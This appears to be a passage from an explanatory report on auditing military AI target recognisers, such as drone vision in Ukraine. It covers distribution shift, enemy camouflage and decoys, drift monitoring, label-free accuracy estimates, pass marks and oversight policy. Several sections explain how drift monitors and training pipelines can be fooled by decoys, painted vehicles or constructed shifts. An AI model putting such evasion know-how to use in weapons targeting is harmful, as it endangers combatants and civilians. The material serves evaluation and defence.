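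Nobody can calculate d before a war, because the field data don't exist yet and the enemy will choose part of them. It is hard to calculate afterwards too because, as Ben-David and colleagues show, finite samples don't give an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions. For example, two sets of photographs taken over the same road on the same afternoon contain no identical images, so a direct comparison would put d at its maximum of 1 even though nothing had changed.

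Ben-David and colleagues propose a substitute that testers can measure by training a second network to tell test images from field images. If the best such network is right 50% of the time on equal numbers of each, it can't tell them apart. If it is right 60% of the time, the distance is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.2, as far as networks of that kind can detect. This takes field images but no labels. However, their bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on the two datasets, and testers need field labels to calculate it. Dummies make that error large, because no model can separate them from tanks by appearance.

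### An enemy who looks for the gap

The Good-Turing estimate of 1.5% unseen mass depends on crews meeting conditions by chance. Suppose the missing condition is smoke, and the recogniser again errs on 60% of vehicles in smoke and 10% elsewhere. If smoke comes only from accidental fires and affects 1.5% of vehicles, the expected error is about 10.8%.

Then the enemy notices that vehicles in smoke survive, and hides 70% of its vehicles behind smoke generators:

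0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 10 = 45%.

The 1.5% estimate was correct for the encounters it came from, but it gave no information about how often smoke would occur once somebody had a reason to make it.

An enemy's fleet can become harder to recognise even if the enemy doesn't understand neural networks. Suppose 1.5% of its vehicles carry something that confuses the recogniser, such as an unusual load. Each week the drones destroy 5% of those vehicles and 20% of the others, and nobody replaces the losses. The confusing vehicles would make up about 11% of the survivors after 12 weeks and 57% after 26. This would happen without any copying, and much faster if the enemy copied them deliberately.

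The search for weaknesses also favours the enemy, who needs only one disguise that works. If each disguise has an independent 10% chance of defeating the recogniser, the chance that at least one of ten will work is about 65%. An enemy who captures a working drone can test disguises in private, and a leaked audit report would show which to try first.

Drawbacks limit which countermeasures the enemy will use. Researchers who study how people, such as loan applicants, adapt to a classifier assume that each person picks the change whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. Smoke gives away a column's position to human observers and driving only at night reduces deliveries, while paint has almost no drawbacks.

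Testers can therefore treat the factors on their list differently depending on who controls them. The drone crew chooses the viewing angle, and the enemy chooses the concealment. Nobody chooses the weather, although an enemy can wait for rain. Suppose the recogniser scores 96% on open vehicles, 70% under nets, 80% under branches and 85% behind obstacles. If 70% of vehicles are in the open and the rest are divided equally among the other three conditions, it scores 90.7% overall. An enemy who puts nets on every vehicle reduces that to 70%. For factors the enemy controls, the lowest score among the options the enemy can practically use is a better guide than the average.

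### How quickly both sides in Ukraine have adapted

Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian strategic bombers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. The next year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said tyres made it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. RFE/RL quoted Moore in a June 2026 report that Russian military trucks had begun to appear with vivid stripes. By then Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The War Zone, a defence news site, describes the stripes as white paint over dark green, covering even the trucks' wheels and tyres.

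Judging by the photographs, Russian units are probably trying to defeat recognisers, but these accounts don't include any measurement of how well the paint works. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, whose laboratory published *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), thinks striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. He told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. One truck already had black and white swirls when RFE/RL published its report, days after the first photographs of stripes. The swirls may have been a response to new software or just another unit's idea.

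Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to attract missiles. A Ukrainian ministry says its strike drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), which gives no error rate. A painted outline should fail all three checks, but a heated, three-dimensional dummy might pass them.

Jamming changed what drones' image-recognition software has to do. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Ukraine pursued drones that can lock onto a target by its image partly because Russian jamming was cutting the link to the pilot, and both sides have focused increasingly on such drones since at least mid-2023. A test in which a pilot corrects the software's mistakes doesn't cover flights in which the pilot has lost the video feed. Links can also be lost for reasons other than jamming. SpaceX blocked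 Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the institute reports that Russian forces have been looking for substitutes.

New drones also change what a recognition system has to identify. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* gives 19 June 2025 as the date of the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and radio control. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that selects its own targets, and in 2026 Russia unveiled another machine-vision drone, the Geran-4.

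Small drones can also change purpose without changing much in appearance. A crew can turn the same drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping components, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains. The swap takes a few minutes in a workshop. This is a case of concept shift, because a system that learned to treat the airframe as a bomber would misjudge it when it serves as a scout or relay.

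A full retest takes longer than most of these changes. At the developers' rate of 400 flights a year, the 59 faultless trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% on striped trucks would take nearly eight weeks, not counting the time to label images and retrain the network. The UK government put the average interval between changes in drone technology at six weeks.

Finding a serious failure takes far less time. If the recogniser identifies two of the first ten striped trucks, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 6% to 51%. That is enough reason to warn crews not to rely on it for such trucks, though ten images could never justify approving it.

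### Detecting drift

An army has several ways to respond to changes after fielding:

| Response | Different conditions | Different mix of targets | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detection | Usually detects them | Often detects it | Misses it if the images look the same |
| Accuracy estimates without labels | Work if confidence falls along with accuracy | Work if each type still looks the same | Miss it |
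| Labelling a random sample from the field | Detects common ones | Detects it | Detects it if the labels rest on independent evidence |
| Growing the test set | Covers them once someone has filmed them | Allows reweighting | Covers it once someone has relabelled the images |
| Forecasting | Covers what planners imagine | Covers what planners imagine | Covers what planners imagine |

Drift detection compares recent inputs with the test data. The Department of Defense requires testers to make timely detection possible. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts both datasets into the same groups and calculates

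PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i is a group's share of the test data and q_i its share of the recent data. For the change from 5% to 40% snow, the PSI is about 0.89. Companies often treat anything above 0.2 as a warning.

The warning would be the same even if the recogniser worked perfectly in snow. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test gave a statistically significant result with no practical meaning. A drone unit that received such alarms at every change of season would soon ignore them.

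Solozobov tested four kinds of monitor on 1.37 million loans from 11 years. One experiment altered the borrowers' features, another altered only the outcomes, and a third altered both. Changing the features raised the PSI by up to 1.84. Changing only the outcomes couldn't affect any monitor's reading, and didn't, because the monitors don't use outcomes. This logical limit applies to drones as well as loans. If the enemy replaces half its tanks with perfect dummies, the images stay the same and the monitors' readings don't change. If it keeps all its tanks and adds dummies, the share of "tank" answers rises and may set off an alarm, but the monitors can't show whether the extra tanks are real.

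Detectors can also miss large, visible changes. Some detectors score how unusual each new case is and look for changes in the pattern of scores. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) gives an example in which such a detector quickly catches one shift in the data but misses a larger one, because the larger shift leaves the pattern of scores unchanged. The example was built to defeat the detector, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident. An enemy who knew the detector could look for such a shift.

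If the software monitors only the objects that the recogniser marks, it never checks a striped truck that the recogniser misses, and the crew sees fewer trucks than are there. Monitoring whole frames avoids this, but one truck changes so few of a frame's pixels that the monitor may still miss it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy on new images from the network's confidence. They set a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled test images above it equals the network's measured accuracy on those images. For the drone recogniser, 93.2% of test images would lie above the cut-off. If 75% of new field images do, the method predicts 75% accuracy on them. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

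They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. A simple recogniser that calls every long vehicle a truck and every short one a car shows why. In the test data, half the vehicles are trucks. Of the trucks, 90% look long, and so do 30% of the cars, because some tow trailers. So 60% of all the vehicles look long, and the recogniser is right 80% of the time.

In the field, 78% look long. Two explanations fit:

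- More cars and trucks tow trailers, but a long vehicle is as likely to be a truck as before. Accuracy is then about 78%.
- Trucks have become more common, rising from 50% to 80% of vehicles, and each type looks the same as before. Accuracy is then 86%.

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which figure is right without knowing, or assuming, what kind of change took place. Most methods assume that the inputs changed but their meaning did not, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

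An enemy can break that assumption deliberately. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, estimate how the mix of classes has changed, on the assumption that each class still looks the same. Suppose the drone recogniser calls 90% of trucks trucks, along with 5% of other vehicles. If trucks make up half the traffic, 47.5% of its answers will be "truck", and an analyst can recover the true share:

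(0.475 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 50%.

Now the enemy paints its trucks, and the recogniser identifies only 30% of them. The share of "truck" answers drops to 17.5%. The same formula then puts the actual share of trucks at about 15%, so the analyst would conclude that most of the trucks had left the road.

Frequent updates add another difficulty because each new model needs its own estimate. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) address this with a method that learns from earlier models whose accuracy is known under many shifts. For image recognition, they created those shifts by editing the lighting, surfaces, backgrounds and camera effects in pictures without changing the correct label. The method could therefore help an army compare how updates perform in fog or at dusk, but it has not been tested on decoys.

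### Triggers, fresh labels and growing test sets

Software can't detect from appearance alone that a familiar image now means something different, so people have to check a sample of cases. Suppose analysts check 100 vehicles the recogniser has marked each week, chosen at random from different flights. If it has usually been right about 90% of the time, a week with only 75 right is strong evidence of a change. The analysts need evidence that the recogniser didn't have, such as a patrol's report or a second sensor, or the same dummies may fool them too. They also need to search some frames in which the recogniser marked nothing.

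Such evidence can arrive late. Solozobov gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud cases, and a drone unit may never confirm what it saw behind enemy lines. A random sample of 100 vehicles will also probably miss a disguise used on only one in 200.

The Department of Defense requires programme managers to write down which events will trigger new operational tests after fielding, but leaves the choice of events to each programme. For the drone recogniser, sensible triggers would be:

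- a photograph of a new paint scheme or the recovery of a decoy
- a new camera, a new theatre or a new version of the model
- a PSI above 0.2 for image brightness
- a weekly score below 85%

The photograph and the decoy are especially useful because people can report them before the drones have produced enough data to show a change. The department also wants testers to support automatic alerts and a way to revert to an earlier version of the model. Reverting helps after a bad update but not against a new disguise, which the earlier version hasn't seen either.

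After a trigger, developers need new images quickly. A pipeline that sends drone footage to annotators and then into training can deliver them within days if the unit has the bandwidth and staff. But it delivers mainly images of what the recogniser already detects. If the recogniser misses striped trucks and the pipeline saves only frames with detections, developers won't receive images of those trucks. The enemy can also use dummies to corrupt the training data without hacking any computer. If annotators label 200 dummies as tanks, the next version will learn to recognise dummies as tanks.

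Some of the new images should go to testers. The Department of Defense wants test plans to define how the independent test set will grow. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 slide deck, advises testers to save data for later because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. The test set should also keep its old strata, because an enemy can wash the stripes off its trucks, and a recogniser retrained on painted trucks still has to find plain green ones.

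A growing test set lags behind the enemy because it contains only changes that someone has already noticed. Its pooled score also changes with every addition, so testers must still score each stratum separately. Brown and colleagues advise evaluators to adjust the mix whenever their expectations of the threat change.

### Testing against threats that have not appeared yet

Testers can try disguises before the enemy uses them, as an opposing force does in a field trial. To estimate how the recogniser would cope with a new paint scheme, they could paint trucks in ten schemes and train ten copies of the network, leaving a different scheme out of each copy's training data. They would then test each copy on the scheme left out. If the scores ranged from 55% to 88%, the low end would be the better guide to the next scheme, because the enemy will keep whatever works, although the next score could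 still be below 55%.

Preparing for the wrong threat also causes errors. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, study people who adapt to a classifier but don't always do what would benefit them most. Designers who expect more manipulation than takes place set the standard too high and reject people who qualify honestly, while those who expect too little let manipulators through. A recogniser trained to distrust anything that might be a dummy would likewise miss real tanks if the enemy used no dummies. Testers should score any recogniser trained this way both with and without the expected threat.

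### Whether fast retraining can replace the first audit

Some developers would rather shorten this cycle than spend months on an audit before fielding. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that serve both civilian and military customers. These companies have more varied data and retrain their models continuously, so their systems mature faster than those from closed military programmes. If an audit takes 12 weeks and developers replace the model every six, the audited model will be two versions old by the time the audit is finished.

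That is a good reason not to rely on an old accuracy figure, but the system still needs testing. Every update produces a new model, which can fail where the old one worked, as Shaya's radar experiments showed. Suppose each update independently has a 5% chance of seriously degrading performance in some stratum. With weekly updates, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Brown and colleagues call for a new evaluation after each change to the design.

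The CSIS finding is about how quickly systems improve, and it doesn't compare errors between companies that test each version and companies that don't. Retraining also starts only after somebody notices a failure, which is too late for people in a civilian car that the first version mistook for a military truck.

Testers can reuse most of the first audit when the model changes. They already have the list of conditions, the checked labels and the test images for each stratum, so they can score an update in hours and spend their time filming whatever is new. An army that skipped the audit would have to build all this during the fighting or send out each update untested.

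Testers can save more time by running the new version alongside the old one on live footage, without letting crews act on the new version's answers. Some payment companies test fraud models this way. If the two versions agree on 9,500 of 10,000 vehicles, analysts need to label only the other 500 to learn which is more accurate. If the new version is right on 300 of those, the old one on 150 and neither on 50, the new version is 1.5 percentage points more accurate across all 10,000. This comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, such as calling the same dummy a tank, so analysts should also check a random sample of the vehicles they agree on.

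## Deciding whether and where a system may be used

After an audit, someone with the authority to field the system has to issue an order based on the findings. Most recognisers work in some conditions but not others, so the order usually has to state which tasks the system may be used for and under what conditions.

### A pass mark for each condition

Suppose the recogniser's task is to point out vehicles to a drone crew, and the army wants it to name at least 85% of them correctly. It's safer to apply this mark to each stratum than to the overall score, and to take account of the uncertainty in each result. A stratum passes if its whole 95% interval lies above 85% and fails if the whole interval lies below:

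| Condition | Vehicles named correctly | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, by day | 384 of 400 (96%) | 94–98% | Allow |
| Clear, at night | 88 of 100 (88%) | 80–93% | Test further |
| Snow, by day | 40 of 100 (40%) | 31–50% | Prohibit |
| Smoke | None tested | None | Prohibit until tested |

If the night score stayed at 88%, testers would need about 550 vehicles to raise the lower end of the interval to 85%. A commander who can't wait might still allow the recogniser to be used at night, but should know that the tests haven't ruled out a true score below 85%.

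Serious errors need a separate pass mark because they may have little effect on overall accuracy. If civilian cars make up 5% of encounters and the recogniser misidentifies one in five of them as a military vehicle, those mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Testing with the crew

The pass mark should depend on what the crew could do without the recogniser. To find out, testers can give crews matched scenes with and without its answers:

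| | Scenes | Crew right without it | Crew right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser right | 800 | 640 (80%) | 760 (95%) |
| Recogniser wrong | 200 | 150 (75%) | 110 (55%) |
| All scenes | 1,000 | 790 (79%) | 870 (87%) |

The recogniser helps overall, but it also talks crews out of some correct answers. They gain 15 points when it is right and lose 20 when it is wrong. If its accuracy is a, the gains and losses balance when

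15a = 20(1 − a), so a ≈ 57%.

Crews do better without the recogniser when its accuracy is below 57%. In snow, where it is right 40% of the time, crews would score 77% alone and 71% with its help. The army should switch it off in snow, unless a trial there shows that crews have learned to ignore it. The 57% threshold is only a minimum, because it weights all errors equally and leaves out the cost of the system.

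The Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. Testers must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that developmental testers should examine "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Language models make such trust harder to achieve. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators can defer too readily to a model's articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

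### Limits that a crew can follow

An order for the recogniser might permit crews to use it for finding vehicles by day, in clear weather, with the camera pointing 30 to 60 degrees below the horizontal. Crews can check these conditions, but they cannot check whether vehicles are concealed, so they could not follow an order that prohibited using the recogniser against camouflaged vehicles. The order should instead tell crews not to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the ground is empty.

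Software can enforce some limits by abstaining, or declining to answer, for example when the camera angle is outside the tested range or the network's confidence is low. Suppose it answers for 800 of 1,000 vehicles and gets 97% of those right. Testers should report both figures, because a recogniser can score highly by answering only the easy cases. They should also report them for each stratum, in case most of the 200 unanswered vehicles were under nets.

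The abstention rule also needs to be tested in the prohibited conditions. If the recogniser still labels 70 of 100 vehicles in snow and gets only 28 of those right, its confidence isn't a reliable safeguard there, and crews would have to switch the recogniser off themselves.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Rare targets cause a different problem. Suppose a detector finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects. On a test set of 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, it flags 900 targets and ten other objects, so about 99% of its alerts are right.

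In the field, perhaps one object in 1,000 is a target. For 100,000 objects, the numbers are:

| | Targets | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are right. The detector works exactly as it did in the test, but other objects now far outnumber targets. The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f],

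where π is the share of objects that are targets, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This share is the detector's precision. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to include precision among a model's metrics, but the figure means little unless testers also state how common targets were. Accuracy is even less helpful here. This detector is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

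For nine in ten alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that level, testers would need a test set of about 30,000 independent ordinary objects, such as sheds, tractors and parked cars, and the system would have to raise no false alarms on any of them.

Even the original detector may be useful for deciding where to look, since checking 1,089 alerts takes much less time than checking 100,000 objects. But an alert alone would be very weak grounds for an attack. A second sensor with the same error rates could help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real targets and about ten of the 999 false alarms, so about 89% of confirmed alerts would be right. If the second sensor repeated 30% of the false alarms, because the same sheds resembled tanks on both, only 21% of confirmed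 alerts would be right.

Crews may also become less careful after dismissing 11 false alarms for every real target. A trial in which half the alerts are real won't reveal this, so testers should include long periods with a realistic number of false alarms.

### What the American manual requires

Developers have an interest in passing, so someone else should check these results. In the United States, each armed service has an agency that runs its operational tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the programmes on a list it keeps, and approves their test plans. The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101 sets four requirements that matter most for an audit of coverage:

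- Testers must withhold an independent test set from the developers.
- Programme managers must give testers access to the training data, the records that describe them and the trained model.
- Testers must define in advance what would make a test adequate.
- Testing must continue after fielding, with a plan for monitoring the system and detecting changes in its data.

The manual gives two examples of adequacy measures. One is how similar the test data are to the training data, which auditors could measure with embeddings. The other is whether the dataset contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment, which resembles set-difference coverage. Neither has a pass mark, so a programme could measure a large gap, report it and still comply.

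The manual also sets no minimum accuracy for fielding. Testers report what they found, and the official who makes the acquisition decision weighs it against cost and urgency. Omitting a minimum is reasonable, because no single score would suit both a photo-sorting tool and a weapon. But the decision then depends heavily on the quality of the report and the independence of the people who write it.

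The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) still listed the manual as in force and unchanged in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026. The manual may change soon. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) promised to "reexamine and overhaul" the office's test policies and manuals. Officials planned in March 2026 to revise department-wide test policies by the end of the year, according to an update to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

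The 2026 AI strategy's waiver board, which meets monthly, may also grant projects exemptions, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board can't waive operational testing before mass production of major weapons, because Congress requires it by law. A rule that exists only in the manual, such as the one on withheld data, lacks this legal protection.

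### Britain, NATO and the law on new weapons

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936*, in November 2024. It puts more weight on accountability than the American manual does. The main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and more senior people must approve the riskiest projects. The American manual is more specific about testing, particularly about withholding data from developers. Britain also has no close counterpart to DOT&E, which reports its findings to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

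Under the reliability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, every AI application should have an explicit, well-defined use, and testing should establish its safety, security and robustness within that use. This is close to the definition of fitness for use. Member states remain largely responsible for testing and certifying their own systems, but in its revised 2024 strategy NATO called for testing arrangements that the whole alliance could use. An army that buys an ally's recogniser could then reuse the test results for conditions that both armies expect, though it would still need to test the recogniser on its own terrain and with its own crews.

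Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use, in some or all circumstances, of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Britain is a party. The United States isn't, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

The words "some or all circumstances" make coverage relevant to the lawyers. A weapon that relies on the recogniser might distinguish tanks from civilian traffic in an open desert but not in a snowy town. Error rates for civilian vehicles in each condition can show this difference, which an overall accuracy score would average out. The lawyers could then make their approval conditional on limits that crews can follow.

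Article 36 doesn't require a particular test method, an independent reviewer or publication of the result. It is also less clear how it applies to software that only advises a crew. A state could treat the drone recogniser as an ordinary intelligence tool and never review it, even if crews fire at whatever it marks. If developers retrain a recogniser after lawyers have reviewed it, the lawyers' finding rests on test results for a different model.

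### How many people do the checking

In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to a GAO audit reported by Military Times (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) gave different totals, of about 94 staff before the cut and 46 after it, probably because it counted people in post instead of authorised posts. The 46 includes 15 military personnel. The order also removed most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff.

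DOT&E's oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes to 173. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who assess individual programmes said they had to take on more, sometimes in fields they didn't know. The reorganisation also abolished the group that handled policy and emerging technologies.

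The gap is widest for the Pentagon's rapid-acquisition route, which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on this route, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Many of these efforts may not involve AI. The services can still test efforts that aren't on the list, but no independent office has to approve the test plans for them. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some testing.

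DOT&E's results don't yet show that testing has become worse. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in fiscal 2025, a share comparable to the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts began. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office couldn't fully assess performance because early tests had produced too little data. When it attached conditions to its approval of test plans, a common reason was that the plans thinly covered arctic and tropical environments. The Army's reviewers had made a similar complaint about the M16 in 1968.

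The office that oversees responsible AI is smaller still. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The office is part of CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. According to GAO, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the undersecretary for research and engineering. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* places the team that removes barriers to AI under the same undersecretary. One official is therefore responsible for speeding up adoption and for much of the checking.

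Some individual projects may lack basic safeguards. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are across the department.

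### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argued that DOT&E did redundant work that the law didn't require, and that this slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon also wanted to place more trust in the services, which run their own tests. Hegseth later said the general aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On this view, troops are in danger while they wait for a perfect system.

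Some critics of the cuts accept part of this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown, that its work was burdensome as well as valuable, and that some reduction might make sense. GAO had also found that Pentagon test policies for most weapons spending fell short of the practices of leading companies, which test new versions repeatedly and involve testers early. But GAO proposed involving testers earlier, which is hard to do with a smaller test staff.

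Other former officials thought the cuts went much too far. William LaPlante, who oversaw Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that programme managers and manufacturers can't be relied on to judge their own tests, and that the Air Force's test centre may lack the influence to get problems fixed. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's former chief scientist, predicted that the smaller office would fail at its mission. GAO's later audit supports their concern about capacity but didn't identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts.

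A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a working recogniser would prevent ten casualties a month, a seriously faulty one would cause 20, and there is a 20% chance that it is faulty. A three-month test would be certain to reveal the fault. Fielding the system immediately would prevent an expected

0.8 × 10 × 3 = 24

casualties that the delay would otherwise allow. If it takes D months to discover a fault in the field and withdraw the system, the expected cost is

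0.2 × 20 × D = 4D.

Immediate fielding is better if D is less than six months. The case for it is therefore strongest when faults are easy to notice and someone is watching for them. It is weaker for a recogniser that misses hidden guns, because a crew may never learn what it missed. Cutting the staff who monitor systems also weakens the case, since faults then take longer to find.

The army could allow the recogniser now in clear weather, where it has passed, and keep testing it at night. The troops would get most of the benefit without waiting three months or relying on it in untested conditions.

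Kane and Chaudhry give another reason not to rush evaluation. They welcome the removal of many old barriers, but think operators will learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and will end up bypassing it. Skipping tests to speed up adoption could therefore leave an army with an expensive system that its operators switch off.

### Vendor data and secrecy

Auditors can only check what they are allowed to see. The Department of Defense wants testers to help write contracts that secure access to a developer's datasets, model parameters and training methods. Buyers should ask for this access before signing, while the supplier still has a reason to agree. If the contract leaves it out, the supplier can later refuse access or charge heavily for it.

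Testers without access to the training data can still run a model on their own images and measure its errors. But they can't check whether that data contained near-copies of those images or showed every air-defence vehicle in snow. They need to make up for this by filming in new places and on new dates, and should state in their report which checks they couldn't make.

The problem grows with the number of suppliers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, in May 2026 the department increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would have a new one to assess about every 11 days.

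Even the government's own testers can lose access to data. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the repository of test data that DOT&E uses. When the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract during the 2025 cuts, it disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own repository.

People outside government see much less. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The department said this was to strengthen operational security. In August the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site for anyone who knew the addresses, and published its own copies. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal laws that require DOT&E to produce an unclassified annual report and the Pentagon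 to make its reports to Congress public.

An enemy could exploit a published list of a system's weaknesses, but outsiders can judge the quality of an audit without learning its most sensitive findings. An army could publish how many conditions it listed, how many it tested and how many the system failed, without naming the conditions. It could also disclose whether the testers were independent and had access to the training data. Cleared auditors and legislators could see the rest. If a summary showed that testers had covered 30 of 48 conditions, the public could ask why the army had approved the system for all 48.
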